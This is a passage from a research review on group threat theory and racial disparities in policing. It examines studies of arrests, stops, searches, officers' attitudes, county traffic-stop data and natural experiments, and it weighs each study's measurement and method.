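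Some of the disagreement may come from how threat is measured. *Racial bifurcation and social control* compares three measures across 1,772 American counties between 1990 and 2023, with jail and prison populations as the outcome. The percentage of Black residents gave inconsistent results. A measure that peaks when two groups each make up half the population did better, and incarceration was highest near that point. But none of the three predicted the incarceration of particular racial groups. The paper's explanation is that harsh treatment meant for one group affects everyone who goes through the same courts. That may be so, but if the theory is about the control of minorities, threat should still predict to some degree how many of them are incarcerated.

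In *Racial Threat and Social Control*, Iancic, at the University of Delaware, proposes a meta-analysis that would pool the results of the American studies and estimate the average size of the effect. Karen Parker, whose 2005 study found lower arrest rates where the Black share of the population was larger, is supervising the work. The 2026 abstract describes coding each study's methods, controls and effect sizes, but gives no results. Pooling could show whether the findings differ by outcome or by the size of the area studied. However, most of the studies control for crime with figures that the police compiled, and pooling cannot correct this shared flaw.

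## Comparisons between neighbourhoods and between stops

Comparing neighbourhoods within one city avoids several of the problems of comparing cities, because one department polices them all under the same laws and the same rules for recording offences. Successive censuses also show which neighbourhoods are changing. In a single census, a neighbourhood that has been 30 percent Black for decades has the same Black share as one that went from 5 to 30 percent in ten years. Blumer's account, in which suspicion of encroachment fuels prejudice, predicts much more alarm in the neighbourhood that changed.

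Because all the neighbourhoods share a council and a police budget, the design cannot show whether frightened voters pay for a larger force, only where the force goes and what officers do there.

It is also unclear whose fear matters at this scale. In the example of Northside and Southside, the fearful people are the city's white majority, who mostly live outside Northside and want it controlled. Their fear should produce more stops where the minority share is high. But the fearful people could be residents of a mostly white neighbourhood where Black families have begun to arrive. This view, which criminologists call the defended neighbourhood perspective, predicts harsher policing of minority residents where their share is still low. Researchers have counted both patterns as support for group threat theory.

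### Neighbourhoods that are changing

Kane, Gustafson and Bruell (2013), in *Racial Encroachment and the Formal Control of Space*, tested the defended neighbourhood version on arrests for misdemeanours, the minor offences that leave officers the most discretion. They argued that minority growth should alarm a neighbourhood only to the extent that it was white to begin with, so they weighted growth by the initial white share. A ten-point rise in the Black share therefore counts as 9 in a neighbourhood that was 90 percent white and as 2 in one that was 20 percent white. According to *Race, Disadvantage, and the Probability of Arrest* (Placzkowski 2024), a University of Maryland master's thesis that reviews earlier tests, the study measured growth between 1990 and 2000 in census tracts in Washington, D.C.

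Growth in the Black share of a tract's population was associated with more misdemeanour arrests of Black people, but only in historically white tracts. Growth in the Latino share was associated with more misdemeanour arrests of minority residents in all kinds of tracts. Differences in offending do not easily explain the result for Black people, because newcomers would have to offend more in historically white tracts than in other tracts.

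The number of Black residents might explain part of this finding, though, as it can for arrest totals in cities. In a tract of constant size, a rise in the Black share from 5 to 15 percent triples the number of Black residents, while a rise from 70 to 80 percent increases it by only a seventh. The finding therefore supports group threat theory only to the extent that the regression holds the number of Black residents constant.

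### Black people in white neighbourhoods

Ferrandino (2015), in *Minority Threat Hypothesis and NYPD Stop and Frisk Policy*, analysed 481,027 of the stops on suspicion that New York's police recorded in 2012. He divided the city into 297 neighbourhoods and measured how often a stop led to a frisk, a search, a sanction such as an arrest, or the use of force. In white-dominated neighbourhoods, Black people's share of each outcome exceeded both their share of the population and the share predicted from their estimated propensity to offend. After he controlled for other factors, differences between groups and between types of neighbourhood remained, but they were far smaller than the comparison with population had suggested.

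Population is an especially poor benchmark in white neighbourhoods, where few of the Black people an officer meets may be residents. The *CPD Racial Disparity Stops Report* (2021) covers traffic stops in Columbia, Missouri. The two police beats with the highest disparity were 3.1 and 5.4 percent Black, yet Black drivers made up 27.6 and 27.7 percent of the drivers stopped there. The Black share of stopped drivers was almost the same in both beats even though the Black share of residents differed, which suggests that many of the drivers lived elsewhere. *Police Keep Eyes on the Street, and on Racial Disparity Data* (Sanchez and Douglas, 2020) reports that officers in Platte Woods, Missouri, which has about 400 residents, nearly all white, made more than 900 traffic stops in a year, none of them of a local resident.

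The usual ratio, a group's share of stops divided by its share of residents, also has a maximum that falls as the group's share of residents rises. In a Columbia beat that is 3.1 percent Black, the ratio can reach 32, but in another that is 27.1 percent Black, it cannot exceed 3.7 even if officers stop only Black drivers. Part of the tendency for disparity to look worst in white areas therefore comes from how the ratio is calculated.

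Rojek and colleagues (2004) tried to improve the benchmark by using the size and racial composition of surrounding places to estimate who drives through a town. Across 92 Missouri municipalities, they found small but persistent racial gaps in the chance of a stop, and larger gaps in the chance of a search or an arrest. The search and arrest gaps are stronger evidence, because researchers can compare drivers who were already stopped without knowing who else was on the road.

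Witherspoon (2010), in *Minority Group Threat and Racial Profiling*, studied pretextual stops, in which an officer uses a minor traffic violation as an excuse to investigate something else, in 113 Missouri municipalities with sizable Black populations. Both the size of the Black population and its growth helped to explain racial disparities in stops and their outcomes. Disparities emerged once the Black population reached a certain relative size and receded at a larger one, as political accommodation would produce. The ceiling on ratios would also make measured disparity shrink in towns with large Black populations, so the fall is weaker support than the rise.

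*Race, Ethnicity, and Structural Variations in Youth Risk of Arrest* (Andersen, 2015) compared the arrest risk of Black and white youths who reported similar levels of delinquency in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. Black youths had a higher risk in every kind of community, and the gap was widest in predominantly non-Black ones. Differences between Hispanic and white youths were not statistically significant. Andersen concluded that the results did not support group threat theory but strongly supported benign neglect, because the disparity was smaller where more Black people lived.

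The defended neighbourhood perspective also predicts that Black youths face the most unequal treatment in white communities, and Kane and colleagues and Ferrandino presented similar findings as evidence of threat. The arrest gap would be narrower in Black areas if police ignored offences there, but also if a Black teenager stood out to them in a white suburb and not in a Black one. The arrest gap alone cannot separate these two explanations. It is easier to see whether officers are ignoring victims in Black neighbourhoods by looking at crimes that victims report.

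### Serious crime in Baltimore

Placzkowski's study covers 112,314 reports of serious offences, from theft and burglary to murder, that the Baltimore police recorded between 2016 and 2018. Baltimore is about 61 percent Black and highly segregated. The study uses census block groups, which average about 960 residents, and examines whether each report led to an arrest. About 9 percent did. The regression controls for the type of crime, which matters because police made an arrest in 40 percent of residential robberies but only 1.5 percent of thefts from cars.

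The chance of an arrest was about 20 percent lower in an all-Black block group than in one with no Black residents, a difference of roughly two percentage points. Neither a neighbourhood's poverty and related disadvantages nor growth in its Black share since 2000 made a detectable difference, though the effect of growth may have been hard to find in a city where more than half of block groups were already over 70 percent Black. Placzkowski concludes that the results support benign neglect.

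The effect is small. In the model without predictors, differences between block groups account for 2.6 percent of the variation in whether a report leads to an arrest. A ten-point difference in every block group's Black share lowers the chance of arrest by about 2 percent. That is about 200 of the 9,823 arrests, far fewer than the 650 or so that Placzkowski estimates over the three years.

Among reports that included the victim's race and sex, those with white victims were, if anything, slightly less likely to end in arrest. This fits poorly with the neglect explanation, which holds that police care less about minority victims, so crimes with white victims should end in arrest more often. The evidence is weak, because nearly a third of all reports lacked the victim's race, and these gaps were more common in whiter areas. Baltimore was also unusual in these years. Protests and a federal investigation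 followed the death of Freddie Gray, a Black resident, after his arrest in 2015, and officers may then have policed less actively, most of all in Black neighbourhoods.

The study is one of very few to separate reports that began with a call from those that began with an officer. A higher Black share lowered the chance of arrest by similar amounts in both kinds of report, and Placzkowski infers that officers perceive threat in the same way whoever starts the encounter. The officer-initiated reports do not support that inference. More than half of the 19,665 were thefts, and fewer than 9 percent led to an arrest. An officer who searches a pedestrian and finds stolen goods already has a suspect, so most of these reports must have begun differently, perhaps with a victim who flagged down a patrol car. The data also omit drug and disorder arrests, which are recorded because an officer chose to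 act.

### Why the results split

Placzkowski reviewed fifteen earlier tests that used arrests as the outcome and found slightly more support for benign neglect than for threat. Whether a study measured the minority share or its growth does not explain the difference in results, because only two of the fifteen measured growth, and one supported threat while the other supported benign neglect. Those two also differed in almost every other way. Kane and colleagues weighted growth by the white share of a tract, while the other study counted Black immigrants in whole cities.

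The findings divide better by type of offence. Kane and colleagues found their pattern in misdemeanours, and Gaston's 2019 study of drug arrests in St Louis supported group threat theory. Levchak's 2017 study of officer-initiated stops found more frisks, but not more arrests, where a larger share of residents were Black. The evidence for neglect comes mostly from offences with victims. The previous section described lower arrest rates for reported violence in heavily Black cities, and Lum's 2011 study of a single city found that officers more often downgraded a crime's classification where more residents were Black. Huff's 2021 study of Phoenix does not fit this division neatly. It covered every kind of contact between police and public, controlled for who initiated it, and found arrests more likely in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods.

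We would expect this division if threat and neglect both operate. Officers can make as many drug arrests as they have time for, but they depend on victims and witnesses to solve burglaries.

The two bodies of research also measure arrests differently. Kane and colleagues counted arrests in a place, while Placzkowski measured the share of reported crimes that led to an arrest. Suppose Northside and Southside have the same number of residents. Victims report 200 burglaries in Northside and 60 in Southside, and police make 16 arrests in Northside and 6 in Southside. Northside has more than twice as many burglary arrests, but 8 percent of its reported burglaries lead to an arrest, compared with 10 percent in Southside. Northside's residents could be right to complain of both too many arrests and too little protection.

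A suspect's race is a separate matter from the racial makeup of the neighbourhood. Criminologists screened nearly 4,500 sources, pooled 27 data sets from 40 research reports, and found that minority suspects were consistently more likely to be arrested than white ones. The average chance of arrest was 26 percent for non-white suspects and 20 percent for white suspects, and the gap persisted across differences in method. A police department might neglect Black neighbourhoods, solving few crimes there, and still arrest Black suspects more readily once it has them. The pooled figure covers only people already in contact with the police, so it does not capture any bias in who becomes a suspect.

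### Where the patrols go

Northside could have many searches because officers spend more time there, or because they treat people differently once they arrive. Vomfell and Stewart (2021), in *Officer bias, over-patrolling, and ethnic disparities in stop and search*, tried to measure these two effects separately. They followed about 1,200 officers of West Midlands Police in England, who carried out 36,028 searches between 2014 and 2018.

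They worked officer by officer because pooling officers' data can reverse a result. For example, one officer might meet 100 Black and 10 white crime suspects and search 20 Black people and 1 white person. A second officer might meet 10 Black and 100 white suspects and search 10 Black and 50 white people. Each officer searches Black people at twice the white rate, relative to the suspects they meet. Together they make 30 searches for 110 Black suspects and 51 for 110 white suspects, so the department appears biased against white people. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total.

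Vomfell and Stewart split the disparity for the whole force into factors that multiply together:

force over-searching = officer over-searching × over-patrolling × remaining factor

Force over-searching is a group's share of all searches divided by its share of the region's population. Officer over-searching is the group's share of one officer's searches divided by its share of residents where that officer patrols. Over-patrolling is the group's share of residents where the officer patrols divided by its share of the region's population. The remaining factor reflects the gap between the median officer and the force's total, since officers who search a great deal can account for most of that total. The table gives the values for the median officer. The last figure for Black people is calculated by division.

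| | Asian people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Force over-searching | 1.26 | 2.79 |
| Officer over-searching | 1.01 | 1.78 |
| Over-patrolling | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Remaining factor | 1.07 | 1.14 |

If the force had spread its patrols in proportion to population and nothing else had changed, it would still have searched Black people at about twice their share of the population (2.79 ÷ 1.37 = 2.04). If officers had searched in proportion to the residents around them, the rate would have been 1.57 times that share. Both deployment and officers' choices therefore matter for Black people, but officers' choices matter more. Some officers searched Asian people more than their share of the local population and a similar number searched them less, a split the median does not show.

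An officer's own ethnicity made no detectable difference. Teams with more white officers searched a smaller share of minority people than mixed teams did, which fits poorly with the idea that white officers use searches to defend their group's position. However, this may partly reflect differences in the teams' work, since some specialise in proactive policing.

The calculation does not fully separate the effects of officers and deployment. Vomfell and Stewart use the 2011 census to describe the areas officers patrol, but the people on a high street at night may differ from those who live around it. Officers also partly choose where they go. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026), a paper on police use of force, points out that an officer who associates a minority with crime may linger on blocks where more of its members live. The calculation would count that bias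 as over-patrolling.

Deployment can itself have an innocent cause. Vomfell and Stewart explain in their executive summary that they inferred each officer's patrol area from the crimes and incidents the officer attended. An officer whom dispatchers often send to a mostly Black area will therefore appear to over-patrol it, even if they are only answering residents' calls. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025) cites two studies showing that searches in London cluster in areas with more economic inequality and larger minority populations, but the locations alone do not show why officers were there.

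Suppose Northside's residents phone the police four times as often as Southside's. Dispatchers send officers there four times as often, and between calls each officer searches passers-by at the same rate as officers anywhere else. This produces the same fourfold gap in searches and drug arrests as before, although nobody in the city fears Northside. A regression of searches on minority share would still show the pattern that threat theory predicts. Controlling for calls would help, but fear of a minority group can also prompt calls. A white resident may phone about an unfamiliar Black teenager out of fear, and a dispatcher then sends officers. This might be how growth in the Black population led to arrests in Washington's white tracts.

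The reason officers were in Northside makes no difference to a model trained on the arrest file. In a real example of deployment affecting records, New York police sent extra officers into small areas called impact zones. *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests* compares those areas with other blocks in the same precinct at the same time of year. Total reported crime fell by 12 percent and burglary by 46 percent. Recorded weapons offences rose by about 37 percent, mainly because officers were taking knives from the people they stopped. A program trained on weapons records would rate the zones as more dangerous than before, while one trained on burglary records would rate them as safer.

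Place and circumstance also account for much of the racial gap in who is frisked or searched during a stop. In more than three million New York stops of men between 2006 and 2013, officers frisked or searched 57 percent of Black men of medium build and 44 percent of white men of the same build, which makes the odds 69 percent higher for Black men. *Black and Hispanic Men Perceived to Be Large Are at Increased Risk* (Milner, George and Allison, 2016) controlled for the precinct, the time, the suspected crime and the officer's stated reasons, and the difference in odds fell to 24 percent. Race could contribute more than this, since officers wrote down those reasons themselves. In Brownsville, a Brooklyn precinct with one of the highest stop rates in the city, officers listed "furtive movement", which can describe almost anything, in half of their stops over four years.

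Deployment can also favour richer areas. In 2022, Rotaru and colleagues built a model that forecasts violent and property crime in Chicago from past reports, then used it to simulate a rise in crime. Simulated arrests rose in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones, and the same happened in other large American cities. They attributed this to stretched police forces giving priority to wealthier areas. The result comes from a fitted model, not from observed increases in crime, and it concerns wealth rather than race. It resembles neglect more than threat, and like the evidence for neglect, it concerns offences that victims usually report. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) reports that the researchers used the result to propose moving patrols to areas that need them more. If impact zones are a guide, those areas would then have fewer burglaries and many more recorded weapons offences.

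## Surveys and experiments on perceived threat

Group threat theory is about what people believe, but in most of the evidence so far, researchers infer those beliefs from census figures. Surveys let researchers ask people directly. In experiments, researchers can also raise the sense of threat in randomly chosen participants and see whether their opinions change.

### Who lives nearby and how dangerous it feels

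Residents may think a neighbourhood is dangerous because it has a lot of crime, so testing whether race affects their judgement requires a measure of crime that does not come from them. Quillian and Pager (2001) point out in *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?* that earlier studies had no such measure. Some relied on respondents' estimates of how many Black people lived nearby, which fear might inflate.

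Quillian and Pager matched surveys from Chicago (1978), Seattle (1990) and Baltimore (1994) with census data and police crime statistics. Residents of neighbourhoods with a higher percentage of young Black men thought the local crime problem was worse, even after controls for two measures of the crime rate and other neighbourhood characteristics. Quillian and Pager focused on young men because the stereotypical street criminal is young and male.

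The control for crime is based on police records, so residents of heavily Black neighbourhoods may still be reacting correctly to crimes that victims there did not report.

Quillian and Pager expected the association to be weaker among Black respondents, and found some evidence that it was. Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush found no such difference in perceptions of neighbourhood disorder. According to Newswise's *Perceptions of urban neighborhood disorder*, a press summary of their study, racial composition influenced Black residents' judgements as much as white residents'. The percentage of Black residents also predicted perceived disorder much better than the measured level of disorder did. Blumer's account does not easily explain this, since Black residents have no dominant position to defend. A stereotype that people of every race absorb explains it better. Which explanation is right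 may matter little for police records, because a needless call about a teenager on a corner can bring a patrol car whatever the caller's race.

Oliver and Mendelberg (2000) doubted that the number of Black neighbours was the main influence on white attitudes. Nearly three-quarters of white Americans lived in municipalities that were less than 5 percent Black, so few competed with Black residents for local services or power. They matched 1,681 white respondents from a 1991 national telephone survey to census data for their zip codes and metropolitan areas, and scored them on racial resentment, negative stereotypes of Black people, anti-Semitism and authoritarianism.

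Living among less-educated white people affected respondents' racial attitudes more than living among more Black people did. Oliver and Mendelberg suggest that petty crime, decay and distrust in low-status areas make people hostile to outsiders in general. The questions about Jews help test this, because competition with Black neighbours could not easily cause anti-Semitism. The finding conflicts with much earlier work, including Taylor's (1998) analysis of twenty years of national surveys, which found more prejudice among white people in metropolitan areas with larger Black populations.

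The racial makeup of the surrounding area affected white views on three policies: helping Black families buy homes in white suburbs, federal job programmes and preferences in university admissions, but only when the area measured matched the area the policy would affect. None of these policies concerned the police. Since most American police departments belong to cities or towns, the same reasoning suggests that the Black share of a city's population could affect white residents' views on policing even where the share in the wider region does not.

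### From threat to support for harsh policing

In King and Wheelock's (2007) account of the theory, minority share matters only through perceived threat. Pickett (2015), in *On the Social Foundations for Crimmigration*, takes the same view and tests it on attitudes to Latinos. He used a nationally representative telephone survey that measured how far respondents saw Latinos as an economic and political threat, and whether they would give police more latitude to stop, search and use force against suspects. White respondents who perceived more threat were more willing to expand these powers. The link was strongest for the power to stop people based only on how they look. A general wish for less crime could explain support for more searches, but it explains support for stops based on appearance less well.

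The result may be specific to Latinos because criminal justice has merged with immigration control, a process called "crimmigration". By 2013 every American jurisdiction automatically checked the fingerprints of people it arrested against a federal immigration database, so a traffic arrest could end in deportation. White respondents who favoured more stops may have wanted fewer immigrants, a motive that would not apply to stops of Black Americans. Pickett also notes that studies of other criminal justice attitudes often find that views about Latinos have no effect. One found that neither prejudice nor stereotypes predicted opinions on drug rehabilitation.

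Skinner and Haas (2016), in *Perceived Threat Associated with Police Officers and Black Men Predicts Support*, surveyed 216 students at a Midwestern university and 269 adults recruited online. The surveys took place in the autumn of 2014, soon after a white officer killed Michael Brown, a Black 18-year-old, in Ferguson, Missouri. Participants rated how much more or less threatened they felt by Black men, and separately by police officers, as a result of the shooting. They then gave their views on police reform and chose which of nine circumstances justified deadly force, ranging from an attack on an officer to an expectation that someone would not cooperate.

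Each additional point of perceived threat from Black men, on a five-point scale, was associated with approving deadly force in 0.9 more circumstances among the students and 0.4 more among the adults. People who felt more threatened by Black men also wanted less scrutiny of officers who use deadly force, but feeling threatened was unrelated to support for body cameras in both groups. Feeling threatened by the police had roughly the opposite associations, with more support for scrutiny and for police forces that match the racial make-up of their communities.

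The student result depends on few people. On the scale, 3 meant no change in threat. The students' average rating of Black men was 3.12, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so their average squared distance from 3 was 0.37² + 0.12², or about 0.15. Any answer other than 3 has a squared distance of at least 1, so at most 15 percent of students can have given one. The same calculation gives at most a third for the adults. The analysis also controlled for race, ethnicity, age and gender but not for political views, which could affect both answers.

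Skinner and Haas then ran experiments using priming, in which a researcher exposes people to a cue that brings an idea to mind before measuring their opinions. Showing students threatening images of police officers did not increase their support for reform, although feeling threatened by police had been one of the strongest predictors of support in the surveys. The sample was only 123, and if half of them saw the images, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about half a standard deviation. Priming an association between Black men and threat could reduce support for reform, but the effect depended on how strongly participants were motivated to avoid prejudice.

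That is the most direct evidence that perceived threat changes opinions about policing, but it is modest. A brief cue is a weak substitute for years of news reports and conversations, so the experiment may understate the effect of lasting fear. But effects that appear in only some participants are more likely to be due to chance than effects that appear in everyone.

### What officers think

White residents' opinions affect police records through politicians and police chiefs, while officers' opinions could affect the records directly. Marier and Fridell (2022) combined census data with a survey of about 10,000 officers in 97 agencies. Officers in jurisdictions with larger Black populations expressed more punitive attitudes towards the use of force, and this relationship was concentrated among white officers.

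Cities with larger Black populations also tend to have more murders, so officers there might favour force because the work is more dangerous. If that were the reason, Black officers should show a similar pattern, unless their assignments differ. The difference between white and Black officers fits better with the version of group threat theory in which white officers share the white public's fears than with Smith and Holmes's proposal that officers feel threatened as police. If they did, Black officers should feel threatened too. The evidence is weaker than a sample of 10,000 officers suggests, though, because officers in the same agency police the same population, so the comparison is among 97 places.

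Officers could also feel threatened by accusations of racism. Trinkner, Kerrison and Goff (2019), in *The Force of Fear*, linked officers' concern about appearing racist to greater support for excessive force. White officers may worry about this more often where more residents are Black. Part of what Marier and Fridell found could therefore be defensiveness about criticism rather than fear of Black residents.

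Weitzer reports that in a Pew survey of 7,917 officers, two-thirds said a civilian had verbally abused them in the past month. Forty-four percent rated their department's relations with Black residents negatively, compared with 29 percent for Hispanic residents and 9 percent for white residents. Ninety-two percent attributed protests over police violence to long-standing bias against the police, though a third also saw a genuine desire to hold officers accountable. These answers don't show whether officers who rated relations with Black residents negatively also police those residents more harshly.

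### County attitudes and traffic stops

Two teams tried to connect racial attitudes to police behavior using the same two sources. The Stanford Open Policing Project collects records of traffic stops across the United States. Project Implicit is a website where visitors report their racial attitudes and take the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task. Someone who sorts faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words, and Black faces with unpleasant ones, scores as preferring white people.

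Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Bias in Police Traffic Stops*, analysed 134 million stops by state patrols in 1,413 counties between 2000 and 2018. For each county, they subtracted the percentage of residents who were Black from the percentage of stopped drivers who were Black. The average gap was 2.75 percentage points. They correlated these gaps with the attitudes of white respondents in each county. The table gives the range of correlations as they raised the minimum number of respondents required to include a county.

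| Attitude of white respondents | Correlation with the gap in stops |
|---|---|
| Timed test linking Black people with weapons | .00 to .03 |
| Stated association of Black people with weapons | .11 to .19 |
| Stated association of Black people with harmless objects | −.08 to .03 |
| Timed test of preference for white people | .07 to .30 |
| Stated preference for white people | .17 to .36 |
| Stated warmth towards white people relative to Black people | .13 to .31 |

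Prejudice predicted the gap better than belief in a link between Black people and weapons. In earlier research on police shootings, by contrast, threat-related stereotypes did matter, and Stelter and colleagues suggest that fear counts for more when an officer must decide whether to shoot. Stults and Baumer also found the reverse pattern for the number of police, where white fear mattered and prejudice did not. The weapons questions test group threat theory only in part, because they cover only fear of violence, and Project Implicit did not supply a measure of the threat Blumer had in mind, a sense that Black people are encroaching on what white people regard as theirs.

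When Stelter and colleagues added the percentage of Black residents or of white residents in a county to the analysis, each predicted the gap, which was larger in whiter counties. Self-reported prejudice remained a significant predictor. Ekstrom, Le Forestier and Lai (2022) also found larger disparities in counties with more pro-white attitudes, but concluded in *Racial Demographics Explain the Link Between Racial Disparities in Traffic Stops* that the counties' racial make-up accounted for the association. The Association for Psychological Science's *Traffic Stops and Race* describes the two papers as independent and concurrent.

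The studies most likely disagree because they measured different people's attitudes. Stelter and colleagues used only white respondents, while Ekstrom and colleagues estimated attitudes for each county's population. Suppose that white people everywhere average +0.5 on a scale of pro-white preference and Black people everywhere average −0.5. A county that is 95 percent white and 5 percent Black will average 0.45, and one that is 60 percent white and 40 percent Black will average 0.10. The county averages differ even though white people have the same average in both. In a regression that includes racial make-up, that variable would correctly account for the whole difference.

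Lai takes a similar view. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Demographics not bias best predict traffic stops* (2022), he explains that attitudes are so closely tied to racial identity that county averages mostly reflect who lives there. He adds that race also affects schooling, health care and where people live, so demographic figures capture more than attitudes do. The two papers are therefore compatible on the main point, that whiter counties have larger disparities and that prejudice among white residents may add to them.

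Both analyses compare the people stopped with the resident population, which is a poor benchmark for the highways that state troopers mostly patrol. Suppose 15 percent of drivers on a highway are Black and troopers ignore race. The Black share of stops would be 10 points above the Black share of residents in a county that is 5 percent Black, and 15 points below it in a county that is 30 percent Black. Whiter counties would appear more biased even though no trooper was biased. Controlling for each county's racial make-up removes much of this error, which favours the analysis by Stelter and colleagues. Some error remains because a white county next to a largely Black city will have more Black through-traffic than an isolated one, and its white residents may also be more hostile to Black people.

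Stelter and colleagues also compared stops made in daylight with stops made after dark at the same time of day, assuming that officers cannot easily see a driver's race at night. The gap was slightly larger in darkness (2.44 points) than in daylight (2.23), and its correlations with attitudes were almost identical in both conditions. Stelter and colleagues take this as a sign that the correlations are robust, but one would also expect it if the correlations came from patrol locations or the error in the benchmark rather than from officers seeing who was driving. They point out that officers may still recognise race in poor light or judge by the type of car.

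In *Racism and Traffic Stops* (Replication Index, 2022), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack re-analysed the published correlations. He found that the different measures fit a single underlying level of racial bias in each county. Counties one standard deviation higher in this bias had, on average, a gap in stops 0.369 standard deviations larger, which corresponds to about 14 percent of the variation between counties. The timed race test did not improve the prediction, so there was no sign of a separate effect of unconscious bias. His model did not include racial make-up, so it does not settle the dispute between the two papers.

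Schimmack objects more to the interpretation. Stelter and colleagues emphasise the social context in which officers work, but he finds it more plausible that officers grew up nearby and share their neighbours' prejudices. County averages cannot distinguish these explanations, and may not show whether residents' bias affects policing or the reverse. Ekstrom suggested in an interview with the Association for Psychological Science that Black drivers might move away from counties where police stop them often, leaving a population that is whiter and, on average, more pro-white. Ross (2015), in *A Multi-Level Bayesian Analysis of Racial Bias in Police Shootings*, warns that county data are far too coarse to identify the causes of racial bias in shootings, and the same applies to stops.

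Larger disparities in whiter counties also go against the simplest prediction of group threat theory, that control increases with the minority share. They could fit the defended neighbourhood version, or reflect minority residents' lack of political power. Shoub, Baumgartner and Epp (2017), in *Policing the Powerless*, found that racial disparities in the outcomes of traffic stops in North Carolina were larger in cities where Black residents made up a smaller share of the population, voters and elected officials, after controlling for poverty, crime and city size. Highway traffic is a less likely explanation here, because the study compared drivers whom officers had already stopped. If political power explains the disparities, white residents need not feel threatened, because police may simply face fewer consequences for treating Black drivers badly.

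### What people say and what officers do

Marier and Fridell conclude that discrimination explains at least part of the racial disparities in police outcomes. Their data cover officers' opinions about force, not the force officers used, so they support a narrower claim. An officer with punitive opinions may work in a unit that rarely stops anyone, and so add little to the arrest records.

Ekstrom and colleagues found racial disparities in several decisions officers make after a stop, such as whether to search or arrest the driver, but no systematic relationship between these disparities and county attitudes. Attitudes might be expected to matter most in these decisions, so the finding is evidence against a simple path from local prejudice to police decisions. However, residents' attitudes are a poor measure of the attitudes of the officers involved.

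Laboratory studies observe behaviour directly. Skinner and Haas cite simulations in which participants were quicker to "shoot" Black targets than white ones and more often mistook objects in Black people's hands for threatening ones. These are split-second reactions, but an officer who pulls over a car or searches a pedestrian usually has time to think. Schimmack argues that this makes stops easier to change, because a department can train officers to stop people fairly without altering what they feel. Stelter and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a department can produce records that reflect local prejudice even if its officers are not prejudiced. Supervisors may send patrols where they will meet more Black drivers, and targets for the number of stops encourage officers to act on slight suspicions.

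Testing these explanations would require data on both the attitudes and the stops of each officer. Vomfell and Stewart had data on officers' searches, and Marier and Fridell had data on officers' opinions, but neither study had both. Officers might also be less candid about race if they knew that researchers would match their answers to their records.

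## Sudden changes: migration, attacks on officers and political rallies

A sudden event can help show whether residents' attitudes shape policing or the other way round, which county averages cannot show. If a minority begins to seem more threatening on a known date, but its members behave as they did the week before, then a change in how police treat them probably comes from the perceived threat. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because it changes conditions roughly as an experimenter would.

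The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that Black drivers make up 20 percent of the people police stop in a county before an event, and 23 percent afterwards. Over the same months, the figure rises from 18 to 19 percent in similar counties where nothing happened. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises:

(23 − 20) − (19 − 18) = 2 percentage points

The subtraction removes changes that happened everywhere, such as holiday traffic or national news, and fixed differences between the counties, such as long-standing poverty, which are a constant concern in regressions on minority share. But it works only if the two sets of counties would have changed in the same way without the event. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check that the two sets followed the same trend beforehand. They also run placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should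 be none. To draw conclusions about bias in records, they must also show that offending did not change.

### The Great Migration

In the second and larger wave of the Great Migration, from 1940 to 1970, four million Black Americans left the South, mostly for cities in the North and West. In *Can you move to opportunity?*, Derenoncourt (2022) measured how the migration changed northern cities.

A simple comparison of cities that gained many Black residents with cities that gained few would be misleading, because migrants went where there was work, and a booming city also has more tax revenue to spend on police. Derenoncourt therefore used a shift-share instrument, which predicts each city's arrivals from events elsewhere. The "share" is the pattern of settlement before 1940, since migrants tended to go where earlier migrants from their own communities had gone. The "shift" is the number of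 people who later left each southern county, which she predicted from southern conditions such as how much farmland was planted with cotton. Machines were replacing cotton workers after the Second World War, so cotton counties lost more people.

Suppose that before 1940, 20 percent of the Black migrants from one cotton county settled in Lakeport and 5 percent in Riverton. If a prediction based on southern conditions is that 10,000 Black residents will then leave the county, the instrument assigns 2,000 of them to Lakeport and 500 to Riverton. Adding up each city's assigned migrants from all southern counties and dividing by its 1940 population gives a predicted increase that does not depend on whether the city boomed after 1940.

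The method would still give misleading results if the early migrants had chosen cities that would have declined anyway. Many northern destinations were manufacturing centres that later lost jobs, so Derenoncourt controls for the share of workers in manufacturing in 1940. She mainly studies the prospects of children who grew up in these places. Where the predicted increase in the Black population was one standard deviation larger, children from low-income families earned about 11 percent less as adults. She suggests policing as one possible explanation.

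City governments in places that received more migrants spent more on police, but not on education, health or infrastructure. These places also had higher murder rates and sent a larger share of their residents to jail or prison. White families moved to the suburbs and left the public schools. By the late 1960s, voters' racial attitudes in these places were closer to those of southern segregationists, and the riots of those years were more severe.

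White opinion hardened, and the extra money went to control instead of schools, as group threat theory predicts. But murder also rose, and better recording is unlikely to explain the rise because police miss few murders. A city with more murders would probably hire more officers even if no white resident minded the newcomers, and a riot gives a council another reason to do so. Derenoncourt's design supports the claim that migration raised police spending, but it does not show that fear was the link. White families may have left and jobs followed them, with violence rising in the neighbourhoods left behind and police budgets rising in response. Migration could have raised spending in this way or through fear, and the design cannot distinguish between the two.

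The timing does not settle the question either. The arrivals began in 1940, but Derenoncourt dates the turning point to the late 1960s and the growth in police spending to the decades after the riots. Blalock's political threat could account for a delay, since it builds up as a minority gains votes, but so could many other changes in American cities during those years. Separating the effect of fear from that of crime requires an event that changes one but not the other, and such events are easier to find over days than over decades.

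### Attacks on police officers

An attack on an officer can make other officers feel in danger within hours without changing the city's population. Joscha Legewie, who worked with Fagan on the study of police killings, examined police stops around four attacks in New York between 2006 and 2012. His records gave the time and place of 3.9 million pedestrian stops. According to a Yale press release, *Study finds violence against police officers can trigger increased discrimination* (Martell, 2016), he compared stops just after an attack with similar stops at the same location just before it.

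Black suspects fatally shot officers in two of the four attacks, in 2007 and 2011. In the other two, a Hispanic suspect and a white suspect killed three officers. After both shootings by Black suspects, police used substantially more force against Black people, while force against white and Hispanic people did not change. The increase lasted three and a half days in 2007 and ten days in 2011, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website. Force against any group did not rise similarly after the attacks by the white and Hispanic suspects. The pattern held after Legewie controlled for the circumstances of each stop and the behavior of the person stopped.

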